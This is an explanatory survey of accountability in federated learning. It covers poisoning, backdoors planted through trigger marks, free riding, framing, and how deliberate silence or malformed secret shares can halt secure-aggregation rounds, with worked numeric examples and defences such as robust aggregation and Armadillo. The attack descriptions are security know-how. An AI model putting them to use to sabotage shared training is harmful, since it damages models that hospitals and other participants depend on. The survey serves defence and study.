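# Accountability in Federated Learning: Identifying Who Poisoned, Withheld or Faked a Contribution

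## Why does federated learning need to know who contributed what?

In federated learning, many participants train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that largely make up the model, step by step until its predictions fit the examples. Ordinarily one organisation first gathers all the examples in one place. In federated learning the examples stay on the phone or in the hospital that produced them, and participants send only proposed changes to the parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Google and Apple have since used it for their keyboards, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).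 Medicine is another active field. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that diagnose cancers, predict sepsis and outline tumours in scans, including a project with 71 participating sites on six continents.

### One round of training

Clients hold the data and train on it. A server, which some papers call the aggregator, sends out the shared model and combines what comes back. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. First, the server selects some clients. If they are phones, it usually selects ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, those clients download the current model. Third, each client trains the model on its own data to produce an update, the change to the parameters that it sends back. Fourth, the server collects and combines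 the updates, and may leave out stragglers once enough clients have reported. Fifth, it applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts.

The usual way of combining is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Client *k* starts from the shared parameters $w_t$, trains for one or more passes over its $n_k$ examples, and ends with its own version, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server averages the versions from all *K* clients, weighting each by the client's share of the *n* total examples. Equivalently, the shared model changes by the same weighted average of the clients' updates, $w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. A client's influence on the model therefore grows with the number of its examples and the size of its update, and the formula does not limit that size.

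Federated learning was originally designed so that the server could average updates without knowing who sent them, which McMahan and colleagues counted as a privacy advantage. They suggested sending updates over Tor, a network that conceals the sender, or through a trusted third party. Their paper did not cover clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates.

The concern for privacy was justified, because in a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to let the server see the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

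Honest updates also differ a good deal from one another, because data in federated learning are mostly not iid (independent and identically distributed), meaning that clients' examples don't all look as if they came from one common pool. One person's messages do not resemble another's. Hatherley and colleagues point out that hospitals use different scanners, and that a first-year resident may label the images at one hospital while several experienced readers label them by consensus at another. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can exploit these differences, which also weaken defences that rely on unusual updates standing out. An unusual update is therefore, on its own, poor evidence against whoever sent it.

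### Phones by the million, institutions by the dozen

Two quite different settings share the name. Specialists speak of cross-device learning when the clients are phones or other gadgets, and of cross-silo learning when they are institutions. Avent and colleagues give these typical figures:

| | Devices | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Taking part in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most or all |
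| Rounds in which one client takes part | probably one | potentially every one |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | fairly reliable |

An attacker who controls a single hospital can do enormous harm, as Avent and colleagues note, and can do it again in the next round, whereas one who controls a single phone may achieve nothing. A hospital is also easier to hold accountable, because it has a name, an address and a contract, and its conduct over fifty rounds forms a record. A phone that turns up once and vanishes has no record, and banning it afterwards does little to the attacker. Attackers can do more with larger groups of devices. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a hidden behaviour in the model even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

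### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals with equal numbers of records train a model that predicts sepsis. In one round, nine of them send an update of +1 for the same parameter, and the tenth sends −20. The average is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the parameter goes down even though nine of the ten updates would have raised it.

A server that sees only the average cannot tell who did this, or even that anything happened, since ten hospitals sending −1.1 each would produce the same average. An honest hospital cannot work it out alone either. It can subtract its own +1 from the total of −11, but it learns only that the other nine updates sum to −12. The −20 can be found only if somebody sees the individual updates, or if the nine honest hospitals pool theirs and subtract them from the total, which means showing one another what secure aggregation would have hidden.

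The −20 is a crude example of poisoning, which means sending updates, or training on data, chosen to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. A subtler attacker tries to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an illustration from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model labels them as birds. The attacker can then put the mark on any picture of a green car and get the same mistake. Accuracy on everything else stays high, so measuring it doesn't reveal the attack.

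Free riding does less visible damage. A free rider takes the shared model, or a reward, while doing little or no training. If the tenth hospital sends 0, the average is +0.9 and the model improves almost as fast as before, so nothing looks wrong. The tenth hospital still gets the model that the other nine trained.

Withholding means deliberately not sending a message that the protocol (the agreed sequence of steps) requires. Under plain averaging, the server can average the updates it received, but in some versions of secure aggregation one missing message can prevent the whole round from producing a result. The server also has to distinguish withholding from dropout, which is a client's failure to respond for any reason, but a client that refuses to respond and one with a dead battery both send nothing.

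Framing makes an honest participant appear guilty. The tenth hospital might send its −20 under the fourth hospital's name, or a dishonest server might log it as the fourth's. The survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a compromised server can also manipulate the averaging, change the clients' weights, hand out different versions of the model, or collude with a client to plant a backdoor. Because participants can be framed, an accusation needs more evidence than the server's word.

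### What counts as accountability

Accountability here means detecting a breach of the protocol, tying it to the participant responsible (attribution), showing evidence that others can check, and imposing a consequence. A system can do some of these without the others. The ten hospitals may notice that the model has got worse but have no suspect, or the server may know who is responsible but be unable to convince anyone else. The definition includes consequences because it follows Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his account, as *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes it, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

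Cryptographers have defined attribution and evidence precisely. In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) wanted a definition that would fit voting, auctions and contract signing, because all of these depend on partly trusted parties who behave better if they can be caught. Their definition starts from a goal, which is the set of protocol runs that count as correct. It adds a judge, a procedure that examines the evidence from a run and returns a verdict. The protocol's designer then writes rules about whom the judge may blame when a run goes wrong in a given way. A protocol provides accountability if it meets two conditions. The judge must never blame a party that followed the protocol. Whenever a run misses the goal, the judge must also blame someone, as specifically as the rules demand, except with some small probability that the analyst has to state.

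Verifiability means being able to detect a failure without being able to name who caused it. The 2010 paper proves that it is a restricted form of accountability. Küsters and Müller (2017), one of whom helped write the original definition, argue in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* that verifiability alone is typically not enough for an election in practice.

Verdicts also differ in strength. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write them as logical formulas. The strongest kind identifies particular parties who each misbehaved. A weaker kind establishes only that someone in a group misbehaved. The ten hospitals could easily end up with the weaker kind. If the server insists that it received −20 from the tenth hospital, the hospital insists that it sent +1, and nobody signed anything, a fair judge can conclude only that either the server or the hospital is lying.

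*Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, a 2020 paper that builds on a definition by Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, ties blame to causation, so the judge should identify the parties whose departure from the protocol was a cause of the failure. Suppose one of the nine hospitals had broken the rules by inflating its +1 to +2. The parameter would have gone down whether or not it cheated, so that hospital would not be to blame for the reversal.

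This approach is a little hard to apply to machine learning. An election has an obvious goal, that the announced result match the votes cast. The corresponding goal in federated learning would be that every client trained honestly on sound data, but nobody outside the client can see the data. A judge can check only whether the messages arrived, had the right form and stayed within an agreed size. A hospital that mislabels its scans and then follows the protocol exactly would pass these checks. The 2010 scheme also uses a separate judge for each protocol and each accountability property, as *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) observes.

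In *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022) extend FactSheets to training with many parties and call the result AF2. FactSheets are standard documents in which the provider of an AI service states how it built and tested the service. The paper defines accountability as a set of claims that must be verifiable, so that evidence supports each step, and undeniable, so that no party can later disown what it agreed to or did. The claims must also be auditable, so that any third party can establish misbehaviour from them, and tamper-evident, so that an attempt to alter the record would very probably be detected.

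In practice, a project owner sets the model, the settings and the rules, such as counting every client's reply equally. The server and the clients log claims about what they did, and a service stores the claims so that nobody can change them and each can be traced to whoever made it. Software compares the claims with the owner's rules, and an auditor receives a single sheet showing any step that departed from the plan. In the worked example, several cities jointly train a model to sort residents' suggestions by topic. With such a log, the ten hospitals could settle who sent the −20, but not why, because the records leave out the data.

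### Reasons for wanting a name

The most immediate reason is to keep an offender out of the next round. In *Towards Node Liability in Federated Learning*, Malandrino and Chiasserini (2021) tried this on a case much like the ten hospitals. Ten clients each held 4,000 images of handwritten characters, with one character appearing ten times more often than the others, which made the data non-iid. One client labelled every letter x as the digit 9. After 50 rounds, overall accuracy had hardly changed, but accuracy on the letter x had visibly dropped.

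Their method works backwards from a bad decision. During training, the server records how far each client's version of the model is from the average, for each layer and round. When somebody questions a decision, the server calculates how much each layer mattered to it, using an existing technique that passes relevance back from output to input. It then multiplies the recorded distances by these relevance values. A client is suspected if its score is well above the average for all clients, twice as high in this experiment. The scores clearly separated the mislabelling client from the rest, while distance alone and a reputation score did so poorly. Training without that client essentially restored the lost accuracy. The method added little time or storage, taking 153 microseconds per decision instead of 130 and 7.2 kilobytes of records per client and round. However, the test had only one offender,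 who didn't try to avoid detection, and the method requires the server to see every client's model.

That experiment also shows the second reason to identify a bad contributor, which is repairing the model. Dropping the tenth hospital from the current round changes −1.1 back to +1. But if it has been sending bad updates for thirty rounds, every honest hospital has since been training from a damaged starting point. The server can go back and retrain only after identifying whose updates to leave out.

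Hatherley and colleagues use the term "federation opacity" for a condition in which neither the developers nor the other sites can inspect a site's training data. In their example, a hospital contributes poor data, the model learns a spurious association from it, and several patients receive the wrong treatment as a result. If nobody can trace the error to that hospital, the other sites may be unable to hold it responsible or discourage future carelessness. The developers may also have to withdraw the model everywhere while they redesign it, which could interrupt patient care at hospitals that did nothing wrong.

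The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no actual incident like it. The paper also somewhat overstates the difficulty by attributing it to the server's lack of access to the data. Malandrino and Chiasserini's server never saw the data either, but it found the culprit from the updates. The argument holds in full when secure aggregation also hides the updates, because the server can no longer inspect them.

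Cryptographers usually give deterrence as the first reason. Graf and colleagues expect the prospect of contractual and financial penalties, and of exclusion from future runs, to keep parties honest. The same reasoning applies to the server. Avent and colleagues consider a "trusted-but-verified" server that is free to cheat but would very probably be caught, which would harm its operator's reputation, finances or legal position. Deterrence is much less effective against an attacker who controls throwaway phones.

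Institutions also care about fair reward. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated projects between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. One major concern was whether all members would benefit equally or fairly, since the member with the least or worst data often gains the most from a shared model. Yet they found only one real use of methods that score each client's contribution, by academic researchers working separately from the clients' own network. Projects instead admit organisations of roughly equal size and ask for roughly equal amounts of data. This avoids measuring contributions, but it keeps small hospitals out and does not reveal a member that supplies the agreed quantity of worthless records.

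Legal liability comes last, after everything else has failed. All of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said that their projects ran on contracts, which cover matters such as the training procedure, the data each party should bring and the penalties for violation. Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives the other parties a way to retaliate after an attack but does not prevent one. A penalty clause is of little use to nine hospitals if they cannot show which of them broke the agreement, or whether the server did.

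### The case for not naming anyone

A server can often limit the damage without knowing who caused it. If it takes the median of the ten hospitals' updates instead of the average, the result is +1. If it cuts every update down to a maximum size of 1, the −20 becomes −1 and the average is +0.8. These methods, called robust aggregation, suit phones particularly well, since identifying a phone would be of little use anyway. However, they can fail against attackers whose updates stay close to the honest ones, and they don't remove the offender. A hospital that sends −1 in every round stays within the size limit and slows the others' progress by a fifth for as long as training lasts.

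Graf and colleagues would call this a choice between preventive security, which aims to make failure impossible under stated assumptions, and accountability, which leaves failure possible but relies on catching whoever is responsible. They see the two as compatible. Accountability may need simpler components and weaker assumptions, and it can also back up a preventive method if that method's assumptions prove false, for example because more participants are dishonest than assumed.

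Deployments so far have tended to do without elaborate attribution. Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about relied on established relationships and one trusted coordinator, and some interviewees considered advanced privacy techniques unnecessary for their purposes. Baracaldo and colleagues also concede that companies may prefer a system that points out faults to one that blames a particular party. This is good evidence about groups whose members already know each other, but weaker evidence about collaborations that never formed because the parties did not trust each other. One interviewee from the financial sector expected that people would eventually not want to rely on a single party.

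Identifying contributors also reduces their privacy. To attribute the −20 to the tenth hospital, somebody has to be able to link that hospital to that update, and updates can reveal data. The privacy loss is greater for phones, because a lasting identifier would let the server link one person's updates from week to week, whereas at present it cannot address individual phones at all. Conversely, Avent and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms that protect privacy can make both attacks and ordinary failures especially hard to detect and correct.

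The participant behind a bad contribution may also have meant no harm. Avent and colleagues list bugs in data preparation, wrong labels and unreliable clients among the routine causes of trouble. Malandrino and Chiasserini point out that their mislabelled letter could equally have come from a sophisticated attacker or an honest client with faulty equipment. A hospital that stores one laboratory value in different units from the other nine hospitals could send −20 in good faith, and the right response would be to phone the hospital.

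Sometimes the outlier is correct. If the tenth hospital treats children and the other nine treat adults, −20 may be the right update for its patients, and throwing it out makes the model worse for the people whom the other data do not describe. Hatherley and colleagues raise a related worry about schemes that reward good conduct by making the model favour well-behaved sites. Patients at other sites are then penalised for conduct that they may not have known about and could not have prevented.

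## How can a participant halt training by sending nothing?

If a server waits for every client's update before averaging, one silent client can halt training. In the ten-hospital project, nine updates would sit on the server until the tenth arrived. The tenth hospital could cause this by unplugging a cable, without sending anything false.

The server usually sets a deadline so that a silent participant can't halt training. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones. The server sets a target number of updates, typically a few hundred, and invites 30% more phones than that. It stops collecting when it reaches the target, and abandons the round only if too few phones report in time. An abandoned round loses little work, because the server starts again from the last completed model. Google's next-word model for its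 keyboard took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, so a saboteur would have to spoil many rounds to have much effect.

A server can normally handle a silent participant by setting a deadline and averaging whichever updates it has. Secure aggregation prevents this because the server can't use any client's message without the others.

### Masks that no longer cancel

Researchers usually compare later protocols with the scheme that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, cite Google's keyboard and the feature that picks out photo "Memories" on Apple's phones as products that use secure aggregation.

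Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the updates 4, 7 and 9, and the masks are 5 (clients 1 and 2), 2 (clients 1 and 3) and 6 (clients 2 and 3).

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +5 +2 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 +6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | −2 −6 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 20 |

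The server adds 11, 8 and 1 and gets 20, the correct total, without seeing the original 4, 7 and 9. The real protocol gives every parameter its own masks. Its arithmetic wraps around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, and it draws the masks from the whole range, so each message looks like a random number.

Now suppose client 3 drops out before sending its masked update, 1. The server adds 11 and 8 and gets 19, but the two remaining updates sum to 11. The surplus of 8 comes from the masks 2 and 6, which clients 1 and 2 added and client 3 never subtracted. The server knows neither mask. With full-range masks the surplus could be any value, so the server could learn nothing about the true sum from the 19. One silent client therefore makes the server lose all three updates, and in a round of 500 it would lose all 500.

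### Rebuilding the missing masks

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 to reveal the masks they shared with client 3. But client 2 might disappear before answering, and client 1 would then have to reveal the mask it shared with client 2 as well. This could repeat up to as many times as there are clients. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each client give the others, in advance, what they would need to recover its masks if it disappeared.

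In their scheme, each client has a secret key. Each pair of clients combines its keys into a shared seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard way to derive a common secret from public messages. Both clients use a pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into the same long list of masks. Anyone who has client 3's key can therefore recompute every mask that client 3 shares with the others.

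Client 3 splits this key into *n* shares using Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979. Any *t* shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. For a threshold of two, the client picks a straight line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. If the secret is 5, it could pick the line 5 + 3*x* and hand out the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree, and in practice the arithmetic again wraps around.

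When client 3 drops out, the server collects enough shares of client 3's key from the remaining clients to recompute the masks, 2 and 6. It then subtracts their sum, 8, from 19 to get 11.

On its own, this repair would create a privacy problem. Suppose client 3 was only slow, and its message of 1 arrives just after the server has recomputed the masks. The server adds back 2 and 6 and gets client 3's update, 9. A dishonest server could read any client's update this way by pretending that the client's message never came.

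Each client therefore adds a second, personal mask that it keeps to itself, and gives the other clients shares of that mask's seed too. Suppose the personal masks are 10, 20 and 3, so the clients send 21, 28 and 4. For each client, the server must now request shares of the key if the client has dropped out, or shares of the personal seed if its message arrived. An honest client never gives both for the same client. If client 3 has dropped out, the server computes 21 + 28 = 49, subtracts the personal masks 10 and 20 and the 8 left over from the pairwise masks, and gets 11. If client 3's message of 4 then arrives, the server can remove the pairwise masks, but this leaves 12, which is 9 plus a personal mask it cannot learn.

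Because every message now carries a personal mask, the server needs the clients' help at the end of every round, even when nobody has dropped out. A large enough group of clients can therefore block any result by refusing to help.

### How many silent clients it takes

The threshold *t* sets how large the group must be. If the ten hospitals use a threshold of seven, the server needs seven of them to send shares at the last step. If four hospitals upload their masked updates and then stop responding, only six remain, and the server cannot unmask the ten updates it has received.

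A lower threshold would make training harder to halt, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest server to read a hospital's update. With a threshold of five, the server could tell five hospitals that the tenth had dropped out and the other five that it hadn't. It would then get five shares of the tenth hospital's key and five of its personal seed, enough to remove both masks from its update.

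Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each client sign the list of survivors that the server shows it. No client releases shares until it has seen *t* signatures on its own list. An honest client signs one list, while a client that colludes with the server may sign two. With *c* colluding clients among *n*, there are at most (*n* − *c*) + 2*c* = *n* + *c* signatures to be had, and two conflicting lists would need 2*t*. The protocol therefore protects privacy if

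$$2t > n + c$$

Their paper gives the minimum thresholds that follow. If the server acts alone, *t* must be at least ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the server may collude with just under a third of the clients, *t* must be at least ⌊2*n*/3⌋ + 1. If only clients misbehave and the server is honest, a threshold of 1 will do. For ten clients, the general condition works out as follows:

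| Threshold | Colluding clients that privacy survives | Silent clients that end the round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

At a threshold of ten, the hospitals are back where they started, with a single silent member able to stop everything. (Nine colluding hospitals could in any case subtract their own updates from the sum and read the tenth.)

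*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), a short workshop version of the scheme, lacked the signed lists and needed higher thresholds of two thirds of the clients against a server that misreports dropouts, and four fifths if the server can also read some clients' memory. The signatures therefore made rounds harder to block, although they added a step at which a client can stop responding.

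This attack is harder with phones. If 300 phones take part and the threshold is 201, 100 must go silent to end the round. If 6% to 10% drop out by accident, an attacker needs only 70 to 82 more, or about a quarter of those selected. That is still a lot of phones to control, and the server picks a fresh set for the next round, whereas four hospitals out of ten could block every round.

### When the silence comes

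The protocol has five steps, and the damage from one client's silence depends on where it falls.

| Step | What each client sends | Effect of one client's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Its public keys | The others leave it out and share no masks with it |
| Shares | Encrypted shares of its key and personal seed | The same |
| Masked update | Its update with all masks added | The others' messages contain masks shared with it, so the server must rebuild its key |
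| Consistency check | A signature on the list of survivors | Its update still counts, but the server has one helper fewer |
| Unmasking | Shares of the others' secrets | The same |

At each step, the server aborts if fewer than *t* clients respond. Otherwise, a client that stays silent in the first two steps does almost no harm, because the masks do not yet exist. Once clients have submitted their masked updates, Google's 2019 system cannot drop any of them. Bonawitz and colleagues write that every device that has committed its update is in the final sum "or else the entire aggregation will fail."

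Silence at the third step can slow a round badly without ending it. The server must recompute the masks that each missing client shares with each survivor. If 50 of 500 clients vanish, that means 50 × 450 = 22,500 sets of masks, as against 500 personal ones when everybody stays. In tests of a single-threaded prototype, with 100,000 parameters, the 2017 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues reports these computing times for the server:

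| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, point out that attackers could drop out on purpose to slow the system down. Faster hardware and better code would shorten all the running times, but handling dropouts would still account for most of the work.

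A client can also stop a round by sending something broken. Each client encrypts the shares it hands out, and the server passes them on but cannot read them. Under the 2017 protocol, a client that cannot decrypt a share at the unmasking step must quit. Suppose the tenth hospital sends unreadable shares to four others. Everyone trains and uploads as usual, and then the four honest hospitals quit, leaving six when the server needs seven. One attacker has stopped a round that would otherwise take four dropouts to stop, and the server sees its victims drop out instead of the attacker.

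Shares can also be readable but wrong. In the straight-line example, the client might give out 12 instead of 11. A server that uses the shares 8 and 14 finds the correct secret, 5, but one that uses 8 and 12 finds 4. A wrong seed produces entirely different masks, so the round ends with a meaningless total. A helper that received a correct share could cause the same error by reporting a false one.

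Bonawitz and colleagues prove that honest clients' updates stay private whatever the others do, but not that the server will get a correct sum, or any sum. They leave detecting such abuse to future work, noting that assigning blame is subtle and often adds several steps to a protocol. Later protocols can identify the cause of an abort or continue despite it.

Some newer protocols are easier to stall because they gain speed by assuming that no client withholds deliberately. In *FASTSECAGG*, Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) argue that attackers target privacy, while dropouts have natural causes such as lost connections. Their protocol therefore tolerates the loss of a random 10% or so of the clients. If more drop out, or if an attacker chooses which ones, privacy holds but the server may be unable to recover the sum. According to the paper, two other fast protocols also tolerate only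 random dropouts, while the 2017 scheme withstands the loss of any set of clients up to its limit.

One of those fast protocols, by Bell and others, has each client share secrets with only a small group of neighbours. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) explains that the server can remove a client's mask only if enough of that client's neighbours answer. If a client had 20 neighbours and the server needed answers from 11 of them, ten silent neighbours would leave the whole sum masked, even if thousands of other clients had replied. The neighbours are chosen at random, so an attacker would need luck or a great many clients to do this. Flamingo's own protocol has a small, randomly chosen group do the unmasking, and works only if fewer than a third of that group are missing or corrupt.

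### How often clients drop out by accident

On phones, deliberate silence is easy to mistake for ordinary failure. In Google's system in 2019, which served about 10 million phones a day, between 6% and 10% of the selected phones dropped out on average because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's state. The rate was higher during the day, when people interrupt the training by using their phones. In logs from one group of users, covering about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% of sessions ended with an accepted update, 22% finished too late for the server to accept the result, and 2% broke off early.

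Most of the late 22% had done nothing wrong. A server that invites 130% of the phones it needs will turn away nearly a quarter of those it invited, even if all of them finish. If a log recorded only whose updates went into the model, these phones would look much like ones that had refused to help.

Later papers still rely on these figures. *LightSecAgg* (2021) tests its protocol with 10%, 30% and 50% of clients dropping out and calls all three rates realistic, citing Google's data. The data support the 10% rate. For the higher rates, the paper points out that at most 10,000 of Google's 10 million daily phones took part at once, but this measures how many phones were connected at any moment, not how many quit midway. The dropout rate also depends on how long the server waits, as Ma and colleagues note, because some clients counted as dropouts would finish if the time limit were longer.

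Even accidental dropout affects some participants more than others. Google required phones to have at least 2 gigabytes of memory and an unmetered connection, which most people in some countries rarely have. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the model, but they relied on live tests before release to catch any harm and had seen none by 2019. Secure aggregation may add to the bias, because a phone must stay connected through several steps before its update counts. Ma and colleagues argue that this filters out weak devices and biases the model towards people with powerful, well-connected ones.

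### Silence aimed at particular clients

Accuracy drops only modestly when clients go missing at random. *Keep It Simple* (2023) found that cutting participation by 75% lowered accuracy by less than 15%. The drop depended on which client was missing and was smaller when that client held less data.

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, tested an attacker that chooses which clients go missing. The attacker controls part of the network and can block messages but not read them. It also joins as an ordinary client, so it receives the new model in every round. It picks a target, such as one category of text, and measures how much the model's error on it falls from round to round. It credits each improvement to all the clients that took part in that round, then averages each client's credits. After 30 rounds, it blocks the clients with the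 highest averages for the rest of training.

In the experiments, 15 clients out of 60 (or out of 100 for the handwritten digits) held the examples of the target category. Accuracy on that category at the end of training was as follows:

| Task | No client blocked | Five random clients blocked | Five chosen clients blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Pictures of clothing | 55% | 53% | 38% |
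| Encyclopedia articles | 53% | 54% | 6% |

The attack barely worked on the digits, where the attacker was much worse at finding the right clients, but on the articles it cut accuracy on the target category to nearly zero. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only about 1% across the tests with encrypted traffic, so a server that monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. In another test on text, blocking five clients cut accuracy on the target category from 87% to 17%, and adding an equally small poisoning attack cut it to zero.

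These federations were small, and each client returned every six to ten rounds, which gave the attacker time to learn which clients mattered. That fits hospitals better than phones, which may take part only once. An attacker could instead choose phones by location. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company that controls a regional network could keep a minority language out of a word-prediction model. The harm is greatest for groups that only a few clients represent, since nobody else's data can fill the gap. These experiments show that an attacker can target dropout, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues class it as an untargeted attack in their survey.

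A client that was one of the few with the relevant data could do this damage itself if it stopped reporting. In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the clients sent their updates, but an attacker blocked the updates from arriving. The server would receive nothing from five clients each time it selected them. If it treated that as misconduct and expelled them, it would make the effect of the attack permanent.

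## What can be done about withheld contributions?

When a contribution is missing, the server has to finish the round and may also want to hold the silent client responsible. Finishing the round is easier, because the server can continue without the client regardless of why the client didn't respond.

### Carrying on without the missing client

Setting a longer deadline means fewer slow clients count as missing, but it can make the server wait much longer. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) simulated message delays for 1,000 clients. About 3.3% of the replies came too late when the server waited 12 seconds, and 1.1% when it waited 22.5 seconds, so including two more clients in every hundred nearly doubled the wait. The simulation covered only network delays, whereas real clients also differ in how long they take to train.

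Over-selection shortens the wait by inviting more clients than a round needs and leaving out the slowest. Google's system, for example, invites 30% more phones than it needs. If speed depends mostly on a phone's age, the server will tend to reject old phones in every round, and their owners will lose battery to training that isn't used. The ten hospitals can't use this method because they have no spare members to invite.

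Asynchronous aggregation removes the shared deadline, so a client that never reports doesn't hold up the others. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which each client trains at its own pace and the server changes the model whenever it has collected a set number of updates, such as ten. A slow client may have started from an old version of the model, so the server divides its update by √(1 + *τ*), where *τ* is the number of versions created since then. An update that is three versions late counts for half. Slow clients therefore keep some influence, but fast ones report more often and their updates get more weight. The method works poorly with pairwise masks, because clients whose masks must cancel have to end up in the same sum.

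None of these methods recovers the missing data, so groups that only a few clients represent still lose out.

### Leaving a client out of a hidden sum

Under the 2017 secure aggregation scheme, a client that drops out leaves its masks in other clients' messages, and the server has to rebuild them. Armadillo avoids the rebuilding by giving each client its own key. The server adds up the encrypted updates in an outer layer, while a group of helpers adds up the keys in an inner layer.

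Before training, the system picks the helpers at random from all the clients. The paper calls them decryptors and uses 512 of them in its tests. In each round, every client draws a fresh secret key, encrypts its update with it, and splits the key into shares, one for each helper. Here is a small version with three clients and three helpers, in which any two shares determine a key:

| Client | Update | Key | Sends to server | Share for helper 1 | Share for helper 2 | Share for helper 3 |
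|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 54 | 53 | 56 | 59 |
| 2 | 7 | 31 | 38 | 32 | 33 | 34 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| Sum | 20 | 93 | 113 | 102 | 111 | 120 |

The server adds the encrypted updates and gets 113. Each helper adds the shares it holds and sends back only the total. The totals 102, 111 and 120 lie on the line 93 + 9*x*, so the server can use any two of them to find the sum of the keys, 93. It subtracts 93 from 113 to get the sum of the updates, 20, without learning any individual key or update.

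If client 3 sends nothing, the server adds 54 and 38 to get 92, the helpers leave client 3 out of their totals, and the keys sum to 81. The difference, 11, is the correct answer for the two remaining clients. Nobody has to rebuild anything, and the round loses only client 3's update.

The real encryption scheme, which Oded Regev devised, also adds a little random noise that the server rounds away at the end. A real key has 256 numbers, while the update may have thousands, so the helpers' work does not grow with the model. Each helper needs only one share for the whole key.

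Clients can still lie, so each one attaches zero-knowledge proofs to its message that it encrypted its update correctly, that the shares it committed to are all shares of its key, and that the update is within a size limit. The server drops any client whose proofs fail.

A client could still commit to the right share and then send a helper a different one. Suppose client 3 sends helper 2 a bad share. Helper 2 notices and adds only the other two shares, getting 89, while helper 1 adds all three and gets 102. The server would calculate a key sum of 115 from these two totals, but the correct sum is 93 with client 3 and 81 without it.

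The helpers must agree on which clients to include. When a share does not match the client's commitment, the helper sends the server a complaint containing the decrypted share and a proof that it decrypted the client's message correctly. The server already holds the message and the commitment, so it can check the complaint, remove the client, and tell all the helpers. A dishonest helper cannot frame an honest client this way, because the proof would fail. Checking a complaint takes at most 138 microseconds.

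In the last step, the helpers send their totals to the server. Some may send false totals or none, so the server uses error correction to find the one curve that fits enough of the totals. With 512 helpers and the paper's settings, this succeeds if the number of silent helpers plus twice the number of lying ones is at most 180, so a saboteur who controls helpers does more damage by lying than by staying silent.

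### What the guarantee covers

Armadillo guarantees that the server gets a valid sum as long as no more than a stated number of clients misbehave, whatever those clients do. The paper's settings allow for up to 5% of clients being corrupt and another 5% dropping out. Under those limits, the chance of drawing a group of helpers bad enough to break the guarantee is less than one in four quadrillion.

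The limits also apply to ordinary clients. To protect privacy, honest helpers stop if the server passes them messages from too few clients. With 1,000 clients and both limits at 5%, they need messages from at least 900, so 101 silent clients would end the round. Google's phones dropped out at rates of 6% to 10% in 2019, so a server using these settings would have to wait longer for slow clients or allow for more dropouts.

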